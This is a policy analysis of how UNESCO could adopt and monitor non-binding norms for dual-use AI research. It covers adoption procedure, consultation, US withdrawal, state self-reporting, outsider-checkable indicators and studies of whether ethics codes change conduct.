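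In *Protein design meets biosecurity*, David Baker and George Church (2024), both prominent in protein design and genetics, want funders, publishers and policy-makers to discourage scientists from using biosecurity as an excuse not to share new methods. They would rather screen and log every order for synthetic DNA, the point where a design becomes physical. That seems better than restricting papers, as long as the screening works. The *Science* paper showed a gap in the screening, and the team that fixed it withheld some details. Cyberattacks have no comparable checkpoint, because software can go straight from a laptop to its target.

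Secrecy can also favour large firms, which keep the best tools and decide who else may use them. Commey's model gives this objection some support. Withholding a model delays only those who cannot get a similar capability another way, and a state agency that can steal or copy a model may have more options than a volunteer who maintains a small software library. Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Public weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders followed by public release in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and public weights with few restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the assumptions. With other input ranges, controlled access came out best in anywhere from 7.7% to 32.3% of combinations.

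Large firms can, however, let an outside body control access. Microsoft handed its sensitive material to IBBIS and does not decide who gets it. A frontier lab could do the same with code and data. Weights are harder to hand over because they are the company's main product, but an outside body could at least choose which defenders get early access and hear appeals from those it turns down.

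## Getting a text adopted by consensus

The clauses drafted in the previous sections would have no standing until governments agreed to them. UNESCO's fixed procedure for this takes at least two years unless the General Conference suspends its own rules.

### The steps in UNESCO's rules

Under the procedure in UNESCO's *Manual of the General Conference* (1996), the Executive Board first examines a preliminary study of the technical and legal aspects. The General Conference then sets the mandate by deciding whether the question needs an international text and, if so, whether it should be a convention or a recommendation. The Director-General, who heads UNESCO's secretariat, sends governments a report, usually with a first draft, and revises the draft in light of their comments. A committee of technical and legal experts appointed by governments can then finish the text before the General Conference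 votes.

The 2021 Recommendation on Open Science went through all of these steps, and UNESCO recorded most of their dates when it submitted the final draft.

| Step | Deadline before the session that votes | Open Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General Conference gives the mandate | one ordinary session earlier | November 2019 |
| Governments receive the first report and draft | 14 months | September 2020 |
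| Governments send comments | 10 months | due by January 2021 |
| Governments receive the revised draft | 7 months | March 2021 |
| Committee of government experts meets | 4 months | 6 to 11 May 2021 |
| General Conference adopts the text | | 23 November 2021 |

The General Conference cannot mandate a text and adopt it at the same session. It has to wait for the following ordinary session, two years later. The first draft must go out 14 months before that session, so the drafters have only about ten months to write it. If the General Conference mandated an AI text at its next ordinary session, due in late 2027, governments could vote on it in late 2029.

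A faster process is formally possible. In special circumstances, the General Conference may suspend most of these rules, including the waiting period, by a two-thirds majority, and a third of the Member States can demand an extraordinary session. A mandate in 2027 could then lead to a vote in 2028. But two thirds of the governments voting would have to agree that the matter was urgent before they had agreed on the content of the text.

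A recommendation needs only a simple majority, so 98 votes would be enough if all 194 Member States voted. Consensus, which means that nobody objects strongly enough to ask for a vote, is a well-established practice, but the rules do not require it. The government experts approved the Open Science draft by consensus, and the president of the Canadian Commission for UNESCO wrote in University Affairs that Member States had adopted the 2017 Recommendation unanimously.

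Adopting by consensus makes sense for texts that nobody can enforce, since a government that loses a vote has a ready excuse to ignore the result. But it also lets a few delegations weaken a text that most others would accept. UNESCO does vote when it has to. In 2005 it adopted a convention on the diversity of cultural expressions by 148 votes to 2, with the United States and Israel against. Delegations negotiating an AI text would have less reason to hold out if they believed the majority might outvote them.

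### How UNESCO revised the 1974 text

UNESCO first tried to write an international code of ethics for scientists, but according to Dickson, this work reached a stalemate. Member States then turned to revising the 1974 Recommendation because they thought they would make faster progress by updating an existing text.

The revision still took four years. In November 2013 the General Conference decided to begin a consultation that might lead to a revision. UNESCO invited comments until 1 November 2014 and planned a further round from February 2015, according to WFSW's *For a revision of the 1974 Recommendation of UNESCO* (2014), an appeal from the World Federation of Scientific Workers to its member organisations. UNESCO (2015) gave the next General Conference a progress report on the preparations. It was by then too late to adopt a new text in 2015, and the following session was two years away.

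Lainé (2017), the federation's president, describes the rest in *A good news from UNESCO*. After about two years of contributions, the secretariat wrote a synthesis and sent it to governments. The federation, which had submitted its members' demands as amendments, was then worried again. But Lainé thought the version that reached the General Conference in 2017 was almost the same as the synthesis of a year earlier. The Conference adopted it on 13 November.

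### What consultation added and what it left out

Comparing the early submissions with the final text gives some idea of what consultation achieved. The UK National Commission for UNESCO wanted a framework for research ethics with far less on employment. The federation wanted to protect and extend scientists' rights at work, arguing that their working conditions could not be separated from the ethical demands society makes of them. Browne, Petropanagos and Copeland (2014), from a technology ethics group at Dalhousie University in Canada, focused on justice and accountability.

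| Request | From | Result in 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cover funders, publishers and reviewers as well as researchers | UK commission | yes, in paragraph 2(c) |
| Name computer science explicitly | UK commission | no, though the text covers every field |
| Delete most provisions on working conditions | UK commission | no |
| Address the insecurity of young scientists | WFSW | yes, in paragraph 27 |
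| Add age, disability, sexual orientation and other grounds to the ban on discrimination | Browne and colleagues | yes, in paragraph 13(a) |
| Replace "public interest" with "common good" | Browne and colleagues | partly: the preamble has the new term and paragraph 38 the old one |
| Include and define the precautionary principle | Browne and colleagues | no |

A match between a submission and the final text does not prove that the submission caused the change, because others may have asked for the same thing. The requests that succeeded mostly added people or values to the text. Provisions that might restrict research were harder to add. The UK commission and the federation disagreed about working conditions, and UNESCO satisfied both as far as it could by expanding the provisions on ethics and keeping those on employment. This helps explain why the Recommendation has 48 paragraphs.

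The precautionary principle is the omission that matters most for AI. Browne and colleagues proposed a definition from COMEST, UNESCO's advisory body on science ethics, under which people should act to avoid or reduce morally unacceptable harm that is "scientifically plausible but uncertain". A lab faces this kind of harm when it decides whether to train a model that might help people make weapons. The final text has no such rule, so a researcher who cites it has to argue from dual use or harm to human welfare.

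In the same year, governments accepted precaution in a declaration on the ethics of climate change. Donders and Tararas quote its article on precaution, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Perhaps governments found precaution easier to accept for emissions than for research, whose freedom the Recommendation was also meant to protect.

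The Recommendation mentions dual use without defining it, so governments never had to agree on which projects it covered. The UK National Commission for UNESCO had listed dual use among the reasons for a revision and warned that controls should not significantly burden legitimate research, but proposed no wording.

If Lainé is right that little changed after the synthesis, most of these choices were made before governments began their final negotiations. He was judging by his own federation's demands, so he might not have noticed other losses. But AI researchers who want a precise clause should probably propose the wording during the first call for comments rather than wait for the committee of government experts.

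### Two faster texts

UNESCO has since produced two texts on new technologies in half the time. The General Conference gave the mandate for the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2019 (UNESCO, *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021) and adopted the text on 23 November 2021. The Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which deals with devices that measure or alter nervous system activity, received its mandate in November 2023, and the General Conference adopted it two years later in Samarkand, Uzbekistan. UN News (2025) reported the adoption on 5 November, while a brochure from three National Commissions, published by UNESCO, gives the date as 11 November.

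| Text | Mandate to adoption | Months | What AI gained in that time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science and Scientific Researchers | November 2013 to November 2017 | 48 | from learning simple Atari games to beating the best human Go players |
| Ethics of AI | November 2019 to November 2021 | 24 | from GPT-2 to GPT-3, with over 100 times as many parameters, and the first widely used coding assistants |
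| Ethics of Neurotechnology | November 2023 to November 2025 | 24 | from chatbots that were weak at competition mathematics to gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad |

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in the same month that the General Conference asked for an AI ethics text. ChatGPT appeared a year after the Conference adopted the text. AI development has sped up since then. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude led jumped in six months of 2026, a quarter of the time that UNESCO's fastest normal procedure takes.

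The 24 months also leave out a lot of earlier work. Smedley (2025), writing for the UK National Commission, counts six years of work on neurotechnology. UNESCO's press release *Ethics of neurotechnology* dates the start of consultation to 2021, two years before the mandate, and mentions more than 8,000 contributions from civil society, companies, academics and governments. Supporters of an AI text could likewise consult and draft now, so that a nearly finished text was ready when the mandate came.

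A short procedure can also include many people. When UNESCO revised another of its 1974 recommendations, on education for peace and human rights, about 3,000 experts from more than 130 countries took part over a year and a half, according to UNESCO. The secretariat held six regional and four thematic consultations before the first draft. The 2017 text took longer mainly because it was not ready for the 2015 session, and there is no sign that twice as many people were consulted on it.

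The extra two years did not make the 2017 Recommendation more precise either. The AI ethics text rejects the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, which UNESCO (2023) describes as a first for an international text of this kind. This rejection is clearer than anything in the 2017 Recommendation on dual use. But the AI ethics text is weaker on dual use itself. The UNESCO draft of June 2021 only lists the term among the issues AI raises, and it does not give researchers a right to withdraw.

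The same draft recommends that states apply the text "on a voluntary basis". Neither the 2017 Recommendation nor the Open Science text that went to the same General Conference contains these words. They add nothing legally, but some governments evidently wanted the reminder for AI. UNESCO later wrote in its brochure that the AI text signals the end of the "self-regulatory model", an ambitious claim for a text that governments apply voluntarily.

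### Who was in the room

Researchers and companies can comment, but governments decide. The experts who write an early draft usually act in a personal capacity, while those on the final committee represent their states. For example, Hervé Chneiweiss, a French scientist, and Nita Farahany, an American professor, co-chaired the neurotechnology group, but Farahany's role did not commit the US government to anything.

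AI developers were barely involved in the 2017 text. The UK commission names eight people in its expert group, including one from a company, L'Oréal, and nobody from DeepMind, already a leading AI laboratory in London. Nobody could fairly blame the commission for this in 2014. A group writing norms for frontier AI today would need people who have worked inside the labs, preferably people who no longer own shares in them. UNESCO's Constitution offers one way to include them, because governments are supposed to consult their National Commission, or scientific bodies if there is none, before choosing delegates to the General Conference.

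The United States was leaving or absent at all three adoptions:

- **2017.** It was a member but had lost its vote in November 2013 because of unpaid contributions, during the session that began the revision. In October 2017, a month before the adoption, it announced that it would leave, and it did so at the end of 2018.
- **2021.** It was not a member. The AI ethics text was adopted by acclamation, meaning without a count, by the 193 states that were.
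- **2025.** It had rejoined in July 2023, but announced in July 2025 that it would leave again.

Under UNESCO rules, a notice of withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the following year, so US membership is due to end on 31 December 2026. A government can rescind its notice before then. In a December 1984 letter, included in the U.S. State Department's *The United States Withdrawal from UNESCO* (1984), the Secretary of State wrote that nothing during the year had persuaded the US government to rescind or modify its notice. The United States stayed out until 2003.

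The United States had to submit the neurotechnology text to its national authorities because it was still a UNESCO member when the one-year deadline for doing so passed in November 2026. It will have left before it has to report on what it did.

China was a member throughout and joined the consensus each time. While the United States was out, China was the largest contributor to UNESCO's regular budget. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sat on the expert group that drafted the AI ethics text. China's agreement shows how little a consensus can commit a state to. Its government runs one of the world's largest camera surveillance systems but accepted a provision against mass surveillance by AI. It may read "mass surveillance" more narrowly than its critics do.

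### What a consensus without the United States is worth

UNESCO could still adopt a text on AI research without the United States, but the government best placed to urge OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to follow it would have no duty to consider it. Chinese labs would also have a reason to resist. If Beijing pressed them to delay a dangerous publication while Washington put no such pressure on American labs, the Chinese labs could complain that only one side was accepting limits.

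The text would still affect some American companies. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and the British government could urge it to protect staff who refuse a project. But managers in California could move the project to a US office. American absence would therefore weaken rights for individual researchers less than limits on what a company may publish, because a researcher in London keeps her protection even if the work moves elsewhere.

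Another option is to take the text to the United Nations General Assembly, where the United States has a seat whether or not it belongs to UNESCO. UNESCO adopted a declaration on the human genome in 1997, when the United States was not a member, and the General Assembly endorsed it the following year, as Donders and Tararas note. Endorsement would not create a duty to report to UNESCO, but it would make the text harder to dismiss as something other countries wrote. Drafters could also seek commitments from the companies themselves, outside UNESCO.

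Weakening the text in the hope of keeping the United States in the consensus would be a mistake. A government that is leaving UNESCO can still object to wording, and the remaining members would be left with the weaker text. If the United States wants a weaker right to refuse military work, for instance, the other members should ask whether it will still be a member when the first reports are due.

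### Whether long consultation is worth the delay

The best argument for consulting widely is that governments are more likely to use a text they helped to write. This matters especially for countries without AI labs, which can suffer from a cyberattack or an engineered disease as easily as those with them. The UNESCO draft on AI ethics acknowledges that low- and middle-income countries have been underrepresented in the debate. An agreement among a few rich countries could be more precise, but it would give the others little reason to protect their own researchers or to cooperate when a dangerous result leaks.

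Later texts also reuse agreed wording. The Open Science text takes its definition of science from the 2017 Recommendation and adds only the words "in cooperation and in competition". This saves negotiators from arguing again about a basic term, but it also repeats mistakes, such as the definition's poor fit with secret company research. If an AI text leaves "dual use" undefined, later laws may copy the gap, so definitions deserve more time than the preamble.

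Consultation has two main drawbacks, vagueness and delay. Vagueness comes partly from trying to satisfy everyone. Drafters can reduce it by using examples when governments cannot agree on a definition. Governments that disagree about what dual use means may still agree that training an AI agent to attack hospitals is an example. If a few states object, they can record their disagreement while the rest keep the example. The majority can also call a vote, although outvoting China on a text about AI would do more harm than outvoting a state with no AI labs.

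Delay is harder to fix. Starting early helps, but even a text that was perfect when adopted would soon be out of date if every change took another two years. The remedy is a short core text with annexes that experts can revise more often. The core would contain provisions that should rarely change, such as the right to refuse work, protection for people who report dangers, and the tests for restricting publication. The annexes would list the capability levels and the examples of dangerous projects that the draft clauses leave to them.

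UNESCO's 2005 convention against doping in sport already works this way. It has an annex of banned substances, which the World Anti-Doping Agency revises every year. The Director-General sends the changes to the states party to the convention, which have 45 days to object. A change passes unless two thirds of them object. An AI recommendation could copy this, with a panel of technical experts in place of the agency. Since the text would not be binding, a government that disliked a new entry could declare that it would not follow it, and would have less reason to block the entry for everyone else.

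The panel would need to include members from countries without frontier labs and exclude current employees and shareholders of AI companies. Otherwise, the companies could gain more influence over the annexes than they had over the core text. Governments would also have to agree on limits to the panel's power when they adopted the core text. They might let the panel add an example of a dangerous project, but not remove a researcher's right to refuse to work on one.

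## Checking compliance through state reports

UNESCO learns what governments do with an adopted recommendation mainly from their own reports, which they write every four years. This works better for a text about ministries and public universities than for one about frontier AI, where most of the relevant conduct happens inside companies.

### How the four-year cycle works

UNESCO's Secretariat drafts a questionnaire, the Executive Board approves it, and governments answer it. According to UNESCO's 2019 briefing paper, the Secretariat also collects information in consultation with partner organisations and combines it with the governments' answers in one report. The Board's Committee on Conventions and Recommendations examines this report before it goes to the General Conference. The procedure does not require anyone to interview researchers or visit a laboratory.

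The first round of reporting on the 2017 Recommendation began in May 2020, when the Secretariat sent out the questionnaire. Answers were due by the end of March 2021, and the consolidated report went to the General Conference that November. According to the Permanent Delegation of Denmark to UNESCO, the national reports covered 2017 to 2020. An event in an AI lab in January 2021 therefore came too late for the first round, and the General Conference would have heard of it through this process in November 2025 at the earliest, almost five years later.

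Following up on the reports is also difficult. The *Review of management and administration* (2026) by the Joint Inspection Unit, a United Nations oversight body, found that UNESCO has no central system for tracking decisions, which limits what its governing bodies can monitor. If the Executive Board asked governments for better information on dual-use research, it could have trouble establishing two years later whether the request had had any effect.

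### How many states report

UNESCO collected the last reports on the 1974 text between 22 December 2016 and 22 May 2017. Its briefing paper gives these dates but not the number of replies. Governments had little reason to put much work into these reports, since UNESCO was about to replace the text.

In 2021, only 35 of UNESCO's 193 Member States (18%) reported on the new Recommendation. UNESCO had tried to make reporting easier. India Education Diary's *National Reporting on the 2017 UNESCO Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* describes a training event at which participants received guidelines and toolkits. The pandemic may have kept some ministries from answering. Reporting also takes significant staff time and money, both for UNESCO and for the countries that report, as UNESCO found when it evaluated its texts on culture.

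Response rates can be higher, however. UNESCO's *A step towards global open science monitoring* (2025) counts 77 countries that had reported on the Open Science Recommendation by June 2025. That is 40% of 194 members, more than double the 2021 rate, and this was also the first reporting round for that text. Open science has librarians, research funders and data managers in many countries who want their governments to take part, whereas no comparable group of officials supports the right to refuse dual-use work.

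For AI, the response rate would be a poor measure of success. If every Member State except the United States and China reported, the rate would be 99%, but the reports would cover at most 15 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025. UNESCO should therefore also publish the share of frontier developers whose home governments have reported. The United States owed a report in the second round, which closed on 31 March 2025, but it is due to leave UNESCO long before the third round.

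States that fail to report face some risk of embarrassment. In a submission to the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine each other's human rights records, UNESCO (2019) noted that Viet Nam had missed two rounds of reporting on each of two education texts. In 2013 an expert group suggested linking the monitoring of the 1974 Recommendation to the same review. But scientists get little attention in that review. Governments had accepted around 60,000 recommendations from one another by 2021, and the Danish delegation found that almost none of them dealt with scientific researchers' freedom of expression.

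### What governments said about themselves in 2021

UNESCO's consolidated report found that a large majority of the reporting states already had norms and standards like those in the Recommendation, but almost none had taken new measures. Perhaps the text mostly described what these countries were already doing, which would be unsurprising because so much of it dates from 1974. Or officials may have looked for an existing law to match each question and stopped there. Self-assessments cannot show which explanation is correct, and they provide no evidence about the 158 states that did not reply.

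The findings on researchers' freedom were more critical. In many countries, public money for research that scientists choose themselves was shrinking. In others, academics had gone to jail on charges that looked like attempts to silence them. No government reported a new measure to protect scientific freedom, but the Director-General knew of several existing, new and proposed laws that could suppress it. The report recommended that Member States find better ways to measure the situation.

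Governments are unlikely to volunteer that they jail academics, so some of this probably came from other sources. Outside monitors already collect such information. Scholars at Risk's *Free to Think 2026* (2026), the twelfth annual report from a network that protects threatened academics, analyses 382 attacks on higher education communities worldwide. The report would not help much with AI companies, because it covers universities.

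The results of the 2025 round went to the General Conference in Samarkand later that year. Sweden welcomed the report and observed that many Member States stressed open science, citizen involvement and access to research data, according to Public & Science (2025), a Swedish organisation whose secretary-general advised the delegation. Sweden also asked for better protection of researchers who face harassment when they speak in public. None of these points concerns results that might be dangerous to publish.

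### What the 2025 questionnaire leaves out

UNESCO built the 2025 questionnaire mainly on structural and process indicators. A structural indicator records whether a law, policy or institution exists, and a process indicator records what a government does to make it work. The questionnaire makes little use of outcome indicators, which would show whether researchers are freer or safer as a result. For a right to refuse work, a structural indicator might be a law against retaliation, a process indicator might be the number of complaints that a labour inspector handled, and an outcome indicator might be the share of objectors who still had their jobs a year later.

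The questionnaire follows the ten "key areas" and shares their main gap, since UNESCO's guidance and explanatory notes for the 2025 round don't mention dual use or withdrawal. The conscience clause falls under the seventh area, whose notes refer to the freedom to do research, communicate results, move, associate and take part in international activities. A conscientious official could still add a paragraph about researchers refusing projects, though the notes don't prompt for one.

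This appears to be a step backwards. The 2020 questionnaire had indicators on policies that promote "freedom of conscience" and on the right to disseminate results. The conscience indicator was weak, because a government could satisfy it by citing a constitutional guarantee of religious freedom, but it at least gave critics something to ask about.

The 2025 notes list limits on publication as examples of restrictions on academic freedom. UNESCO groups university policies that restrict the dissemination of findings with censorship laws, strict defamation laws and national security laws that may restrict research on sensitive topics. If a government introduced a careful review of AI results that could help people attack hospitals, the obvious place to report it would be next to censorship, so a ministry might reasonably leave it out. Paragraph 38, which contains the tests for a fair restriction,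 falls under the fourth area, but the notes there deal with open science and credit for indigenous knowledge.

The notes for other areas have similar gaps:

- Whistleblower protection appears, but for people in academic settings who report violations of academic freedom. An engineer at a company who reports a dangerous model is outside that description.
- The notes on ethics mention European guidelines on AI and the review of new technologies. Their example of a duty to consider social effects applies to publicly funded projects, and most frontier AI research is private.
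- "Surveillance for peacekeeping missions" is an example of technology that serves peace, with no prompt to consider how else someone might use it.
- Export controls appear once, under technology transfer.
- Paragraphs 17 and 43, on urging other employers to follow the text, fall under the tenth area. The notes there cover laboratories, public funding and patents.

The British government, for example, could report on the seventh area by citing its 1998 whistleblower law and its 2023 act on free speech in universities. The report would be accurate, but it would not show whether a researcher at Google DeepMind can leave a cyberattack project or appeal when the company holds back her paper, and the government would not need to find out. If nobody collects this information, the Secretariat cannot summarise it and the Board's committee cannot examine it.

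UNESCO kept the questionnaire short so that more states would reply, and it left detailed questions on some subjects to the questionnaires for its other science recommendations. The Board had looked into combining the work two and a half years earlier, in UNESCO's *Implementation of standard-setting instruments, Part IX* (2022). Dividing up the subjects makes sense for open science, which has its own text and reports, but it does not help with a right that exists only in the 2017 Recommendation. UNESCO is also preparing a library of indicators for more detailed analysis, which would be a good place to restore dual use.

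A small number of people might be enough to bring this about. Before drafting the 2020 questionnaire, UNESCO invited advice from National Commissions, university chairs and other partners, and received 35 replies. A handful of precise proposals from people who have worked in AI labs would stand out among so few replies.

### Shadow reports and the call for more rigour

In its 2021 report, the Danish delegation proposed letting professional and civil society organisations submit "shadow reports", independent accounts of what their government has done. UNESCO would keep these in the same database as the official reports. The delegation also wanted formal hearings in each country before its government replied, and a consolidated report that used outside data systematically. These proposals were not official positions of the Danish government. They addressed a weakness in the reporting process,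 since only a minority of the states that reported in 2021 had consulted their scientific community.

UNESCO adopted part of this. The 2025 guidelines encourage governments to consult scientists, professional associations, civil society and private companies, and UNESCO committed to publishing the national reports on its website. Publication lets a union compare what a ministry wrote with what its members experience. But consultation remains voluntary, the official report contains only the government's answers, and the guidelines do not provide for shadow reports.

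The Executive Board then called for "more rigorous implementation" of the Recommendation, with a particular focus on the freedom and safety of researchers. On 3 October 2023, 36 Member States took part in an online dialogue that UNESCO organised with the Netherlands, and in November the General Conference set up a programme on scientific freedom and the safety of scientists (UNESCO, 2024). In February 2024, eight countries, including Denmark, Chile and South Africa, asked the Board to welcome a Call to Action on the same subject (UNESCO, 2024).

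The Call to Action has thirteen points. The most useful one for monitoring asks for shared indicators, periodic reports and a global observatory. The draft decision that accompanied the Call requested a report every year, which would be much more frequent than a four-year cycle. The sponsors listed the financial implications as "none" and hoped for voluntary contributions and seconded staff. That probably made the proposal easier to accept, but an observatory that depends on voluntary support may not last.

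The call for rigour led to activity on only part of the Recommendation. The Call to Action treats researchers as people whom others threaten, and it contains nothing on dual use, leaving a project or what private employers should do. *Protecting Scientists Means Protecting Humanity’s Future*, by the Kenya Delegation to UNESCO, has the same emphasis in its account of a later UNESCO dialogue, describing laboratories damaged in conflict, harassment, and scientists forced to leave their countries. UNESCO is right to work on these problems, which are graver than most of what happens to AI engineers in California or London. But the programme does not address the situation of a well-paid engineer whose employer wants her to build something dangerous.

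For a dialogue in Paris in June 2026, UNESCO announced a new tool to help governments assess their policies on scientific freedom and find gaps. It scheduled two hours of the two-day meeting for the public and reserved the rest for Member States and invited experts. Officials may be franker about failures at home in closed discussions, but outsiders would learn nothing from the tool unless governments published the results.

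### Two other ways to measure progress

An EU-funded project, Responsible Research and Innovation Networking Globally (RRING), worked with UNESCO on indicators for the ten key areas. Jensen describes measures at five levels: national policy, research funders, research organisations, individual researchers and the public. The project planned to test these measures in the United States, India, Ireland, South Africa and Lithuania. It drew on existing surveys of research culture and of public attitudes to science.

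Measuring at several levels shows where a norm stops being passed on. For example, a government might have written to every AI lab about the right to refuse work, and every lab might have a policy on it, while most engineers have never heard of the right. A questionnaire to the ministry would reveal only the letter. But RRING organised its indicators around the same ten key areas as the questionnaire, so it could easily miss dual use too. For AI research norms, contractors or outside testers would also be more useful to survey than the general public, because they see more of what a lab does.

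UNESCO uses another method for its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Its Readiness Assessment Methodology, published in 2023, covers a country's laws, society and culture, science and education, economy, and technical infrastructure. An independent consultant or research organisation usually works with a national team to gather evidence from statistics and interviews as well as documents. The result is a country report with recommendations. Dozens of countries have taken part.

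This assessment improves on a questionnaire because someone outside the ministry does much of the work and the government gets a list of things to change. But the government has to agree to the assessment and can influence how harsh the report is. "Readiness" also describes how well prepared a country is to govern AI, so a country could have excellent laws and a lab that ignores them, or poor laws and no frontier lab. An assessment for AI research norms would need a section on individual developers, with interviews that their managers do not attend.

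### Indicators that an outsider could check

A text on AI research norms should use indicators that do not rely on governments' accounts of themselves. Ideally, a journalist or union official could check each figure without special access. The indicators below follow the draft clauses on refusing work, reporting danger and restricting publication.

| Indicator | How an outsider can check it | What it can miss |
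| --- | --- | --- |
| Date on which the government urged each developer to follow the text, with the developer's reply | read the published letters | a polite reply that changes nothing |
| Share of developers with a published appeal route for withheld papers | read the policies | appeals that researchers are afraid to make |
| Share that publish their standard employment and exit agreements, with no ban on reporting dangers | compare them with copies from former staff | special terms for senior people |
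| Share that promise equivalent work or a period of full pay to staff who refuse a project | read the policies | informal penalties, such as dull assignments |
| Number of publication restrictions in force, by ground, and the share past their end date | consult a public register with general descriptions | restrictions that the developer never registered |
| Share of long restrictions on which an independent reader has published an opinion | count the opinions against the register | a reader who is too close to the developer |
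| Share of staff who know where to report a danger and think they could do so safely | read an anonymous survey run by a university or union | people who do not trust the survey |

If a government has sent none of these letters, everybody can see that it has not done even the urging that the 2017 Recommendation asks for, so the letters are still useful for checking compliance, though they may look trivial.

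Each percentage needs to be calculated from a fixed list of developers. Otherwise a government could improve its figures by leaving out developers that would lower them. A text on AI norms could use Epoch AI's public list of notable models and count every developer that has appeared on it in the past two years.

The result also depends on whether the government counts developers or researchers. Suppose a country has ten developers employing 1,000 researchers in total, and the four that have published an appeal route employ 900 of them. Then 40% of developers have published a route, but 90% of researchers have access to one. The 90% figure better describes the protection of researchers, but readers need the 40% figure to see that six developers haven't published a route. Governments should report both, since they would otherwise choose whichever looked better.

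A published appeal route is only a structural indicator, and a company can write one with little effort, so the policy should come with figures on its use. Suppose researchers at the four companies file 30 appeals in a year, get 24 decisions by the deadline, and win publication in 6 of those. Then 80% of appeals get a decision on time, and a quarter of those decisions favour the researcher. If no researcher ever won, the appeals would look like a formality. The company supplies these figures, so the independent reader who decides the appeals should publish a separate count.

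Counts of complaints are harder to interpret. The 2020 questionnaire included the number of complaints as an indicator for research institutions, but a lab may have no complaints because its staff are content or because they are afraid to complain. A rising number can be a good sign if people have begun to trust the system. The staff survey helps distinguish these cases, because few complaints are more reassuring when staff confidence is high than when it is low. Small labs would have to pool their survey results so that managers could not identify who had given which answers.

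Outsiders cannot check some of the most important facts, such as whether a lab has registered every result it withholds. Classified projects would appear in the figures only if a government inspector with clearance supplied a total. A shadow report can at least flag such gaps, for instance when former employees describe a withheld paper missing from the register. UNESCO should publish the shadow report beside the government's report and invite the government to reply.

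Outside researchers could collect most of these figures every year from public documents, without waiting for governments' four-yearly reports. They already score AI developers on how much they disclose. Governments could then use the yearly data in their own reports and explain any figure they dispute.

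## Testing whether non-binding norms change conduct

A norm that no court can enforce may still change what people do, in at least four ways:

1. People can cite it, for instance when they refuse to work on a project. If this works, people who know the norm should act differently from people who don't.
2. Lawmakers can copy it. Its wording should then turn up in later laws, perhaps years before anyone's conduct changes.
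3. Outsiders can use it to single out laggards. Conduct should then improve mainly where outsiders can see it, and mainly among companies and governments that care about their reputation.
4. Governments and companies may promise more than they would in a treaty, since breaking the promise costs them less. Non-binding texts should then be more ambitious than binding ones, with a wider gap between promise and practice.

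That gap makes the evidence hard to interpret. If a company promises ten safety measures and takes six, it has broken four promises, but it may have done more than a company that promised three and took all three. To tell whether the promises changed the first company's conduct, we would need to know how many measures it would have taken if it had promised nothing, and few studies can estimate that.

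Studies also measure different kinds of success. For a right to refuse dangerous work, a study could measure whether engineers know they have the right (awareness), whether their company has written it into its policies (formal adoption), whether engineers who object leave projects and keep their jobs (changed behaviour), or whether fewer dangerous systems get built or misused as a result (reduced harm). Most of the evidence is about awareness and formal adoption, which are the easiest to measure.

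### Whether people know that a norm exists

The World Health Organization's 2010 code on recruiting health workers from abroad closely parallels a UNESCO recommendation. It is voluntary, and the organization's 193 member states adopted it at their annual assembly. It asks richer countries not to recruit actively from countries with severe shortages of doctors and nurses, and it relies on governments to report on themselves every three years. In the first round, in 2012, only 37 governments reported taking steps to implement the code. A similarly small number reported to UNESCO at all in 2021.

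Tam, Edge and Hoffman (2016), in *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment*, surveyed people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States four years after the code's adoption. They wrote to 393 people who recruit, regulate, study or set policy on health workers, and 44 replied. Of these, 18 were largely unaware of the code, although they worked in fields such as workforce planning and licensing. Respondents who described their colleagues tended to think senior academics knew the code but health workforce planners did not.

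The response rate was 11%, so these figures are rough. True awareness was probably lower, since people who have never heard of a code have little reason to answer questions about it.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, adopted its first code of ethics in 1972. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, questioned 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and only 38% of them knew that the ACM had a code. Employers could raise awareness cheaply by putting such norms into contracts and training. But that would help only if knowing a norm changes people's decisions, which the rest of the study tested.

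### Showing software developers a code of ethics

McNamara and colleagues asked participants to imagine starting work as lead developer at a new company, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other read that the ACM code was the backbone, and saw a short version of it. Participants then chose between two actions, or "unsure", in each of 11 situations. Most came from real dilemmas developers had posted online, about things like collecting user data and reporting problems.

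The code had no statistically significant effect on any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made diesel cars run cleaner during official tests. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 would have written software to evade a test, and so would 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

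The experiment is weaker evidence against codes than it looks. Both groups had just read that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal. An employer who offers neither might get worse results. The groups were also small. In the situation about a responsibility to report, 71% of professionals with the code and 59% of those without it chose the same option. That difference would be useful if it were real, but a good chance of detecting it would require about 225 people in each group. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody risked a job by refusing.

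None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards would have written the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may be more careful in other ways too, so the scandal may not explain the difference. Still, the result gives drafters some reason to include an annex with concrete examples of dangerous projects, which people may remember better than a principle.

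Research in other fields is more favourable to codes. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. Perhaps a company's own code works better because it comes from the people who decide on promotions. However, one of the two studies that found no significant effect was about corporate codes, and McNamara and colleagues modelled their own study on it.

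### Impact statements and checklists

Conferences can go beyond showing researchers a norm and require them to apply it to their own papers. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement on its broader impact, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers.

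About 10% of the papers opted out, for example by declaring the requirement "not applicable". The average statement was 169 words, and the longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. Three quarters of the papers on theory included a real statement, even though the organisers had said that very theoretical work did not need one. But the statements contained more synonyms of "positive" than of "negative", with 4.6 per statement against 3.6.

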